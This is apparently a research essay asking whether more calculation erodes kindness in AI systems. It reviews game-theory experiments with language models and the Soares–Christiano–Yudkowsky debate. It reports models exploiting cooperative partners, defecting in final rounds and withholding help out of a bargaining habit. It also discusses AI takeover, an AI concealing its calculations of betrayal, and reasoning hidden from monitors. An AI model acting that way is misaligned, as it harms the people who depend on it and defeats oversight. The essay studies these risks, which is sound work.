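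Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which don't reason at length, chose Green in the harmony game only about 60 percent of the time. In one case GPT-4o explained that Blue was probably safer because its partner had a competitive reputation, which would be sensible in a prisoner's dilemma but is wrong here. The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 chose Green every time, so they were evidently not just repeating the advice to defect.

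However, this test is easy, and de Melo and colleagues ran it only once per condition for each newer model. The newer models also beat the older ones when the researchers reduced the amount of thinking, so part of their advantage probably came from training.

Even if the models do calculate, they need a goal. Li and Shirado explained to the model how to earn points but never told it to earn as many as possible. Yet one of GPT-4o's five-step chains ended with a step about uncertainty and self-interest. GPT-4o supplied that goal itself, perhaps because players in a game usually try to score. A person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest with her friends, and a model that defects for points may likewise be playing the game as it understands it.

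The same arithmetic favors contributing if a player in the public goods game gives the others' points more than a third of the weight of her own. Hare's archangel, which weighs everyone's interests equally, would contribute every time, and more thought would only make it surer. A model that contributes by reflex but defects after reasoning may have had a habit of giving without the goal of benefiting others.

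The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. Li and Shirado began every prompt with "You are participating in a study", and the games are famous enough to recognize without that cue. It's unclear which way this would bias the results. A model might cooperate to make a good impression, or it might treat the question as a game theory exercise and give the textbook answer.

Li and Shirado suspect that training is responsible. Developers often judge reasoning models on exams and competitive games, where one player's success is another's failure, and models may then play the same way in games where everyone can gain. Li and Shirado didn't test this, but it would fit the large differences between developers.

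### Calculating badly

In another experiment, Li and Shirado had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds. On average, groups of GPT-4o gained 3,932 points and groups of o1 gained 740. These totals must leave out the 100 points that each player received every round, because even a group that never contributed would have kept 4,000. With those points included, the GPT-4o groups finished with 7,932 and the o1 groups with 4,740.

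So the reasoning models themselves scored much lower. Keeping the points was still the best choice for each o1 player in any single round, but the players mistakenly treated every round as if it were the last.

Suppose nobody is contributing and nine rounds remain after the current one. A player who contributes now loses 50 points. If this persuades all the others to contribute from then on, and she does too, she gains 100 points in each of the nine rounds. Contributing once is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 50/900, or about 5.6 percent. The o1 players didn't know how many rounds remained, but they could see that the game kept going.

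In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, because it kept its own points and shared in what GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less. In groups with two of each, the share of players contributing fell from 57.5 percent to below half. Exploiting a partner worked only until the partner cut its contributions, and a chess program with a short search can miss similar delayed losses.

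Other experiments found similar short-sightedness. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models often defect after calculating the value of a single turn, which leaves them worse off. In *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, groups had to invest for some time before anyone gained. Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers chose for its reasoning ability, kept its resources, and its groups stagnated. Llama3-8B cooperated and reached the profitable stage. These two small models differ in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about reasoning.

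David Guzman Piedrahita, who also worked on CoopEval, helped run a version with sanctions in 2025. Before each round, a model chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could spend tokens to reward contributors or punish free-riders. Llama 3.3, which doesn't reason at length, contributed about 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average and joined the group with sanctions up to 99 percent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5.4 tokens and joined that group 28 percent of the time, so it mostly avoided the group most likely to make its partners contribute.

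These failures weaken the experiments as evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably notice that a game was continuing. The experiments are better evidence about what happens when a reasoner of modest ability overrides a good default with its own calculations. As in the invented example of the kind default, the models lost more through their errors than they gained by calculating.

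### When cooperating pays

Better calculation should increase cooperation wherever cooperating benefits the player. In Bear and Rand's model, for instance, deliberation leads agents to defect only where nobody can punish them. The newer models in de Melo and colleagues' experiment roughly fit this pattern over 20 rounds of the disguised prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated 91.2 percent of the time with a partner that rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections, but only 17.7 percent of the time with one that tried to exploit them.

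The newer models cooperated between 52 and 57 percent of the time, and the older ones between 43 and 57 percent. The newer models weren't less cooperative, though they discriminated more between partners. An analysis that pooled the older models with human players found 74.4 percent cooperation with the generous partner. The comparison between newer and older models is imperfect, because the newer ones had to explain every decision, while the older ones in the main runs did not. *SODE* found a similar pattern: reasoning models settled near mutual cooperation when the partner was generous and near mutual defection when it was exploitative.

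Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so it separates players who cooperate for future benefits from those who cooperate anyway. With a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. Otherwise, its choice depended partly on pictures of the partner's facial expressions.

Affonso found a similar split in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in the first round and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round, whereas people typically do so 10 to 20 percent of the time.

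GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were pleasant only as long as it benefited them, as Yudkowsky expects of a mind that only calculates. Claude's behavior looks more like cooperation as a default or as a goal. However, Affonso notes that Claude may not have applied the argument that it could safely defect in the last round. Even if Claude did cooperate by default, these games don't show whether it would still do so when it could gain much more by defecting.

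Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules so that selfish players would have a reason to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. Suppose the players sign a contract that requires anyone who defects to pay the other 2 points.

| Your choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
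|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Defect | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

Cooperating now earns more whatever the partner does. Tewolde and colleagues let the models propose and accept contracts like this. They also tested mediators, which players could let decide for them. For example, a mediator could cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does, so that nobody who uses it is exploited.

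Contracts and mediators restored cooperation best. Repeated play also helped, but much less when the partners varied. With these arrangements, cooperation also became more common when the researchers simulated a population in which the highest-scoring models spread, a kind of selection that otherwise favours defection.

Tewolde and colleagues found in the models' written reasoning that they justified most of their decisions at least partly by their own gain. This is good news for anyone designing a market for AI agents, but it isn't kindness. A contract works only if the other side can enforce it, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent enforcement.

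### Do the games predict anything else?

Li and Shirado cite earlier research finding that people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others and to be more helpful outside the laboratory. Their own results suggest that models are less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its points in the dictator game but defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

Affonso found that models that cooperated more in social dilemmas didn't ask for less when they bargained over how to divide a sum. He left open whether any of these tendencies carry over to negotiations in ordinary language with real money at stake. Gemini 3 models always defected in the last round of Affonso's games but often cooperated in de Melo and colleagues'.

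Small changes to the prompt can matter more than reasoning does. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. With reasoning switched off, Meta's Llama 4 Scout cooperated in one dilemma 100 percent of the time when it saw no history, 0.2 percent when it saw one round, 99.3 percent when it saw three and never when it saw five. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated almost every time, however much history it saw. A researcher who had tested only one of these settings could have concluded that the model almost always cooperates or that it almost never does.

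*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) did find models withholding help in an experiment outside the textbook games. The agents shared a cooperative objective and could help one another without losing anything themselves, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still withheld help. It used words such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private notes, although the task involved no trading. The rules did not reward bargaining, so o3 seems to have already had the habit.

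GPT-4.1-mini, by contrast, almost never withheld help on purpose but did badly because it lacked the skill for the task. Both models would have seemed uncooperative from the results alone.

The researchers acknowledge that the notes may also be rationalizations of choices the models made for other reasons. If o3's notes are accurate, though, it was uncooperative because it applied a stored idea of how agents deal with each other where that idea didn't fit, and careful calculation would have led it to share.

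## If heuristics remain, would kindness be one of them?

The o3 agents that withheld help for no good reason were probably following an unkind habit. So even if every physical mind needs heuristics, those heuristics need not be kind. Soares thinks an AI would probably end up with few habits that humans would recognize as kind. Christiano thinks nobody has good grounds for being so sure.

### Other ways to earn trust

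In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares sets out to refute the view that minds might commonly come to care about others for their own sake, as humans did, if they grow up among other agents, gaining when they play nicely and losing when they cross them. Supporters point out that no simple change to human psychology would make people much better at leaving descendants. Most people are not sociopaths, and people are fairly good at spotting a partner who wants a deal but doesn't care about them.

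Soares agrees that kindness was useful. Kind ancestors had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because kindness made it easier to form alliances and build trust. But adopting some of a partner's goals is only one way to get that benefit. He suggests others, such as having a history of honesty, having a mind that partners can read, or merging completely with potential allies.

Suppose two AI systems run neighbouring warehouses and want to share a crane. Each could check whether the other had honoured its last ten thousand contracts, or inspect the other's program. They could even become one system whose goal combined both of theirs. Any of these would give them the benefits of trust without either caring what happened to the other. Humans keep patchy records of one another's honesty, can't read minds and can't merge, so they have had more use for kindness.

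This argument applies even to a mind that isn't an ideal optimizer and calculates little. A substitute for kindness only has to do the same job better, or equally well with fewer resources, and it can itself be a heuristic, such as "Deal only with partners who have a clean record." Limits on computation therefore don't protect kindness from being replaced.

Soares also thinks that a mind could adopt its partners' goals and still not be kind in any way humans would recognize. It would have to settle how much of a partner's goals to adopt, how long to stay patient, how to guard against fakers and which kinds of cheating to notice. A very different mind would probably settle these questions differently than humans did. Power corrupts humans, for example, but something else might corrupt an AI, and its developers wouldn't know to guard against it. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It,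 Everyone Dies* makes a similar comparison with submarines, which move through water well but don't quite swim.

### What reflection might remove

An AI might also acquire some real kindness and then lose it. Soares imagines one that is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless actions when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. When it notices the conflict, it might decide that game theory is right and replace its kindness with other tools that serve the same purpose, without valuing that purpose for its own sake. Or it might notice that it cares only about a smiling person in front of its camera. It could resolve that inconsistency by starting to care about people it can't see, or by ceasing to care about the person it can.

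Soares calls these specific examples implausible, but they illustrate a claim he also made about the diamond-making AI, that the outcome depends heavily on how a mind settles its conflicts.

The claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how a mind would revise its kindness. A mind that replaces kindness with a tool that "does the same work" is judging kindness by what it achieves. If the AI values its users' welfare for its own sake, a tool that earns their trust but leaves them worse off doesn't do the same work. Soares could reply that a newly trained AI may have no settled view of why it is kind, and that the part that reasons abstractly about strategy may be the part that reflects on the question. Developers would then need to know what the AI thinks about when it isn't interacting with anyone.

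### Is kindness rare?

Yudkowsky listed contingent facts behind human kindness to show how unlikely kindness is. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the list. He understood Yudkowsky to be giving evolved aliens perhaps a 5 percent chance of being kind and trained AI systems a chance of about zero. He objected that nobody had shown that humans were unusually lucky in the things on the list, and that if many separate factors each add a little kindness, other species will have some of them too.

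Suppose 20 things can each make a species kinder, each has an even chance of arising in any species, and humans have ten of them. Another species then has a 99.4 percent chance of having at least five. If only one thing could make a species kind, half of all species would lack it. A longer list of causes therefore makes it less likely that humans are an extreme case, as long as the effects of the causes add together.

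The result reverses if kindness needs all ten human causes at once, because the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. Christiano thinks the causes on the list simply add up, while Soares's point about details suggests that many things have to go right together. They disagree partly because Soares is usually asking whether an AI would have something close to human kindness, while Christiano is asking whether it would use even a tiny fraction of its resources to help weaker creatures get what they want.

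A tiny amount of kindness could be enough for an AI to keep people alive. A billionth of the Sun's output is about 20,000 times the power humanity uses today, and Christiano doubts that an AI willing to spend even that fraction on kindness would need to let people die. He thinks humanity as a whole would spend well over a millionth of its resources on whatever weak creatures exist. The more mixed an AI's preferences are, the more likely they are to include a kind one. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people.

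Soares replied that "helping weaker creatures get what they want" could mean many things, most of which would end badly. An AI might grant people's wishes one at a time and leave them somewhere they would never have chosen to go. He doubted that humans would do much better with aliens, since he guessed that humans would rather teach aliens the meaning of friendship than give them what they asked for. Christiano answered that ordinary kind people try something else when they see that someone hates their help. The exchange moved Soares a little, and he allowed at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an unaligned AI would keep people around and change them to suit itself instead of killing them.

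### Training gives AI some of the same causes

Christiano also argued that someone could write a similar list for AI. Developers train models in settings where being kind to humans is a very good strategy, and they train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind. They also expect the models to at least appear kind. A machine could find it just as absurd that human evolution would produce anything kind.

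Yudkowsky expects this training to go wrong as evolution's did with food and sex. Ancestors who craved sugar and fat ate well and had more children, and now their descendants buy ice cream. Ancestors who wanted sex also had more children, and their descendants use condoms. In both cases, the desire matched evolution's "target" in the old environment but no longer does. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies this argument unevenly. Humans kept their kindness far outside the conditions that produced it, so similar causes might leave an AI with some too. He would accept a probability of 50 percent or somewhat lower for that outcome, but he thinks a figure near zero is a joke.

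His comparison is a good argument against being nearly certain either way, though one species is very little evidence. The cases also differ, because an AI that people rate for kindness has a reason to understand kindness very well and display it, and it can do both without valuing kindness. One reader of the exchange came to think aliens were likelier to be kind than Yudkowsky supposed, but still doubted that AI would be. The reader expected a system to become superhuman before kindness became one of its own values, even if some part of it represented kindness correctly.

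Christiano did find it compelling that evolution shaped humans while they were, in his word, "dumb", whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agreed that long enough training would remove an AI's kindness, but only if kindness were a significant disadvantage in that training.

The size of the disadvantage matters too. Suppose a kind habit lowers an AI's average score by one part in a million, while its scores vary by about 10 percent from one training episode to the next. It would take about ten billion episodes for the difference to be as large as the random error in the average, so training would have trouble detecting the habit. If the habit instead loses the AI a contract in one of every ten negotiations, training would detect it quickly. Kindness that requires large sacrifices is therefore much more vulnerable to being trained away than the tiny amount Christiano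 has in mind.

### A game in which it pays not to look

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) describes a game in which calculating one's advantage is free, yet the player who calculates still does worse. Everyone discussed so far has assumed that calculating is at worst a waste of effort.

Ana and a partner run a market stall. At the start of each round, Ana gets an envelope stating how much she could gain by cheating her partner in that round. She can open it or leave it closed, and opening it takes no time or effort. She then cooperates or cheats. Her partner sees both choices and can leave or carry on. If he carries on, there is another round with probability w.

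Suppose each of them earns 1 in any round when Ana cooperates. When she cheats, she earns 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 12 in the tenth, and her partner loses 20. Let w be 0.8, so that a partnership that nobody breaks up lasts five rounds on average. The table gives Ana's average total earnings.

| What Ana does | Partner leaves if she looks | Partner leaves only if she cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5 | 5 |
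| Looks, then cooperates anyway | 1 | 5 |
| Looks, and cheats only when the gain is 12 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Always cheats | 3 | 3 |

Calculating is the best strategy against a partner who doesn't care whether Ana looks. She cooperates in ordinary rounds, cheats when there's a lot to gain, and totals 7.5. But this partner loses 3.9 on average, so he would do better to leave as soon as she opens an envelope. If he does, calculating brings her 2.1, and she does best by never looking. A faster brain wouldn't help her, because she loses by being seen to calculate.

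Hoffman and colleagues show that cooperating without looking is stable, but cooperating while looking is not, when

p·c_low + (1 − p)·c_high ≤ a/(1 − w) < c_high

Here p is the chance of a small temptation, c_low and c_high are the gains from cheating when the temptation is small or large, and a is what Ana earns by cooperating. The middle term, a/(1 − w), is the value to her of a lasting partnership. In the example, the condition is 3 ≤ 5 < 12. The partnership is worth more than the average temptation, so Ana does well by staying honest without looking, but it is worth less than the largest temptation, so her partner can't trust her if she looks.

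With these payoffs, Ana benefits from not looking if the partnership can expect to last at least 3 rounds but fewer than 12. A shorter partnership isn't worth preserving. In a longer one, even the largest temptation is worth less than the future rounds, so her partner need not worry about whether she looks. He also need not worry if cheating hurts him only a little. If he lost 5 instead of 20, he would still benefit on average from a partnership with an Ana who calculates.

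None of this guarantees cooperation. It is also stable for one player to always cheat and the other to always leave. In simulations where successful strategies spread, some populations settled on that outcome and others on cooperating without looking, depending on the payoffs and the starting mix of strategies.

### Friends who don't keep accounts

The game suggests that people don't track favours among friends for a different reason from the one Yudkowsky gives, which is that early humans couldn't keep track. Hoffman and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated more with a stranger who had just given them a gift, but no more than usual with a friend who had. People were also offended when a close friend immediately returned a kindness, but not when a stranger did. Evidently people can keep track of a recent favour and choose not to when the other person is a friend.

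People also judge others by how they decide. In another study that Hoffman and colleagues cite, readers thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of someone who hesitated first. The biologist Robert Trivers had explained this in 1971 by arguing that someone who makes amends out of calculation may cheat later, when cheating looks safer.

In the economic games reported in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), concern for reputation led people to cooperate without calculating, as a signal that others could rely on them. If kindness were only a way to save effort, people would have no reason to use it as a signal.

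In the game, Ana avoids looking at what she would gain by cheating, but she can think as hard as she likes about what her partner needs. Hoffman and colleagues point out that voters want politicians to weigh the deaths a war would cause, but not its effect on the politicians' own chances of re-election. A superintelligence could likewise use all its computing power to help people without considering what it would gain by cheating them, and that would still be kindness.

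### When not looking stops paying

The model assumes that nobody can look secretly. This is roughly true of humans. Deliberating slows people's responses, widens their pupils and raises their heart rate, and the questions they ask can also give them away. A machine could calculate the gains from betrayal in a thousandth of a second, wait for a natural pause and then agree warmly.

The same thing happened with people in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014). Participants first chose between a generous and a mean split of some money, and later others decided whether to trust them. A generous choice earned the most trust when the participant hadn't known it would matter later and the observer could be sure it was genuine. It earned less when it could have been strategic or a lie. When mean participants could lie about their choice, they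 did, and then betrayed the people who trusted them.

Reasoning models write out their steps, so some of their calculation is visible. Hoffman and colleagues discuss taboo trades, such as selling a child, where people condemn someone just for considering the offer, and condemn them more harshly the longer they consider it. Users might react the same way to an AI that wrote out the case for betraying them and then decided against it. But if developers punished such reasoning in training, the model might only learn to calculate without writing it down.

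A completely readable mind wouldn't need to avoid looking either. Ana's partner cares whether she opens the envelope only because he can't tell what she will do after reading it. If he could inspect her mind and confirm that she would cooperate even for a gain of 12, she could open every envelope in front of him. Like Soares's readable mind, she would earn trust without kindness. Not looking therefore helps only when others can see whether an agent is calculating but can't see what it will decide.

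The advantage also ends when the agent no longer needs its partner. Suppose the rare temptation is to take over the whole market, and is worth 1,000 instead of 12. The average temptation rises to about 102, far above the 5 that the partnership is worth, so Ana should cheat without looking. People who fear superintelligence are thinking of this situation. However, if an AI learned during training not to look, and never faced a temptation that large there, training would not have changed the habit. The habit could then last into a situation where it no longer benefited the AI, which is roughly how Yudkowsky explains the kindness that humans still have.

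### Cooperation from understanding other minds

A mind that keeps calculating might also become more cooperative because it understands others better. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a simulated agent that does this, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses whatever maximizes

U = own payoff + Σ (each other player's payoff × belief that the player has this same U)

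The belief is a probability. If the agent is certain that another player values others as it does, it counts that player's payoff as much as its own, and if it is certain that the player is selfish, it ignores the payoff.

Suppose Bob can give up 1 so that Alice gains 3, and Alice then has the same choice. He thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is a reciprocator, a 25 percent chance that she is selfish, and a 25 percent chance that she is always generous. Giving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to him, so he gives, but Alice keeps her money. If players do the opposite of what they intend 2.5 percent of the time, Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator falls to about 5 percent. Giving is now worth about −0.86, so he stops. If Bob had refused first, her refusal would be much weaker evidence of selfishness, because a reciprocator might also have refused him.

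To make that distinction, Bob needs to know what Alice thinks of him, which depends on what she thinks he thinks of her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the regress by having each agent track the beliefs any observer would form from the events that everyone in a group witnessed. This works well when interactions are all private or all public. If different people witness different events, the number of groups to track can reach 2^N for N players, which is 1,024 for ten players and about a quadrillion for fifty. So even this agent relies on a shortcut, which can itself require too much computation.

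In their simulations, every decision had different payoffs, and more successful types of player spread through the population. Bayesian Reciprocators became more common than selfish players when pairs met for at least three rounds, and in nine-round games they did so even when almost 30 percent of actions were mistakes. They also did well when each pair met only once, if enough of the other players were watching. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they beat well-known simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Those strategies stopped sustaining cooperation when more than about 10 percent of moves were errors.

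This is a useful counterexample to the idea that reasoning about others leads an agent to drop its concern for them. But selfish players won when games lasted fewer than three rounds, when too few players could see what others had done, or when players misperceived at least 7.5 percent of the actions they watched. The selfish players in the main simulations also chose whatever had the highest payoff in the current round, so none of them behaved generously for months while waiting for an opportunity worth 1,000. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect a false cooperator to reveal itself after a few defections, but it might need only one large defection.

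The agent is also described as a "parochial cooperator" because it values only players it recognizes as sharing its way of valuing others. An AI of this kind could treat humans very well if it recognized them as reciprocators. If it decided they were selfish, it would not care about their interests at all, however weak they were. Human kindness to animals doesn't depend on such a test, and neither does the small allowance for weaker creatures that Christiano describes.

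### Kind rules that more computing improves

People could also give an AI kind heuristics on purpose. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from contractualism, the view that people should act on principles that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement takes a lot of time and information, so the paper proposes approximations. An AI could ask the people involved to negotiate, simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way, or apply a stored rule. The stored rule is cached computation, because it records the result of an earlier bargain.

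The AI would choose the method m that maximizes

E[ (Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N) − C(m) ]

where Δu is how much each person gains compared with having no agreement, and C(m) covers the computation, storage and information that the method uses. Multiplying the gains protects people who might otherwise get nothing. If two people divide 10 units equally, the product is 25. A split of 9 and 1 gives 9, and a split of 10 and 0 gives 0.

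Levine and colleagues tested a simple version by varying the instructions they gave four language models. They wrote 120 easy cases, in which following the usual rule is right, and 120 hard ones, in which breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In one case, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the colleague who owns it can't be reached.

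When told to follow rules, the models used few tokens and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both but used the most tokens. When told to choose a method according to the stakes and how unusual the case was, they fell in between. The smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gained most from the last instruction.

The accuracy figures call for some caution, because Levine and colleagues wrote both the cases and the answers. They defined the right answer as the one a negotiation would reach, so in the negotiation instruction they asked the models for the same reasoning that had produced the answer key.

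Their proposal still shows clearly how calculation can replace a kind rule without replacing kindness. They describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, one household invites all the affected neighbours to a late party, and they all agree to it. A police officer who doesn't know this would enforce the ban. An AI that knew about the agreement and understood what the rule was for could let the party continue. With more computing, this AI relies less on rules and gets better at giving people what they would agree to, because its calculation already counts their interests.

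An unaligned AI might use the same mathematics differently. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and the AI could seize 95 by force and destroy the other 5. An agreement can add only 5 units to what the AI could seize, and the product of the two sides' gains is largest when they split those 5 evenly, which gives the AI 97.5 and humans 2.5. If seizing control would destroy half of everything, the same method gives humans 25. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements based on coercion, so an AI that accepted their standard would not measure gains from what it could take by force. But an AI that cared only about its share would have no reason to accept that standard.

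### When calculation would displace kindness

Calculation can replace kindness only if the kindness serves some further goal, such as making sales or gaining power. Similarly, someone who walks to work to save the bus fare will probably stop if her employer gives her a bus pass, but someone who walks because she enjoys it won't. If an AI values people's welfare for its own sake, more calculation will help it find better ways to look after them.

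The further goal may belong to the training process instead of the AI. An AI could care about its customers while its developers reward it only for sales. The AI would have no reason of its own to stop being kind, but the training could still remove its kindness.

Kindness must also conflict with the further goal often enough to matter, which depends partly on how developers score the AI in training. In any single round of the envelope game, cheating earns Ana more than honesty does, at least 2 compared with 1. Over the whole partnership, though, honesty earns her 5 and constant cheating earns her 3. Scoring an AI one deal at a time would train the honest habit away, but scoring the same model on the same temptations over the whole relationship might strengthen it.

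Finally, something has to rewrite the cached habit. In most products, a language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. If it concludes during a conversation that honesty brings no advantage, it may act on that conclusion, but its habit of honesty remains. The habit might even override the conclusion, as happened in the chess network that found a winning sacrifice and then played a safer move. A lasting change would require further training, perhaps by something like expert iteration, which would store the conclusion as a new habit. An AI that revised itself or helped train its successor could also make the change.

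All these conditions could hold at once if developers trained an AI on competitive deals, scored each deal separately and kept training it as it got better at predicting people. Its kindness would then disappear while it was still far from an ideal optimizer. An AI trained on long relationships with people who could see how it made decisions might stay kind as it became much more capable, at least until it faced a temptation larger than any in its training.
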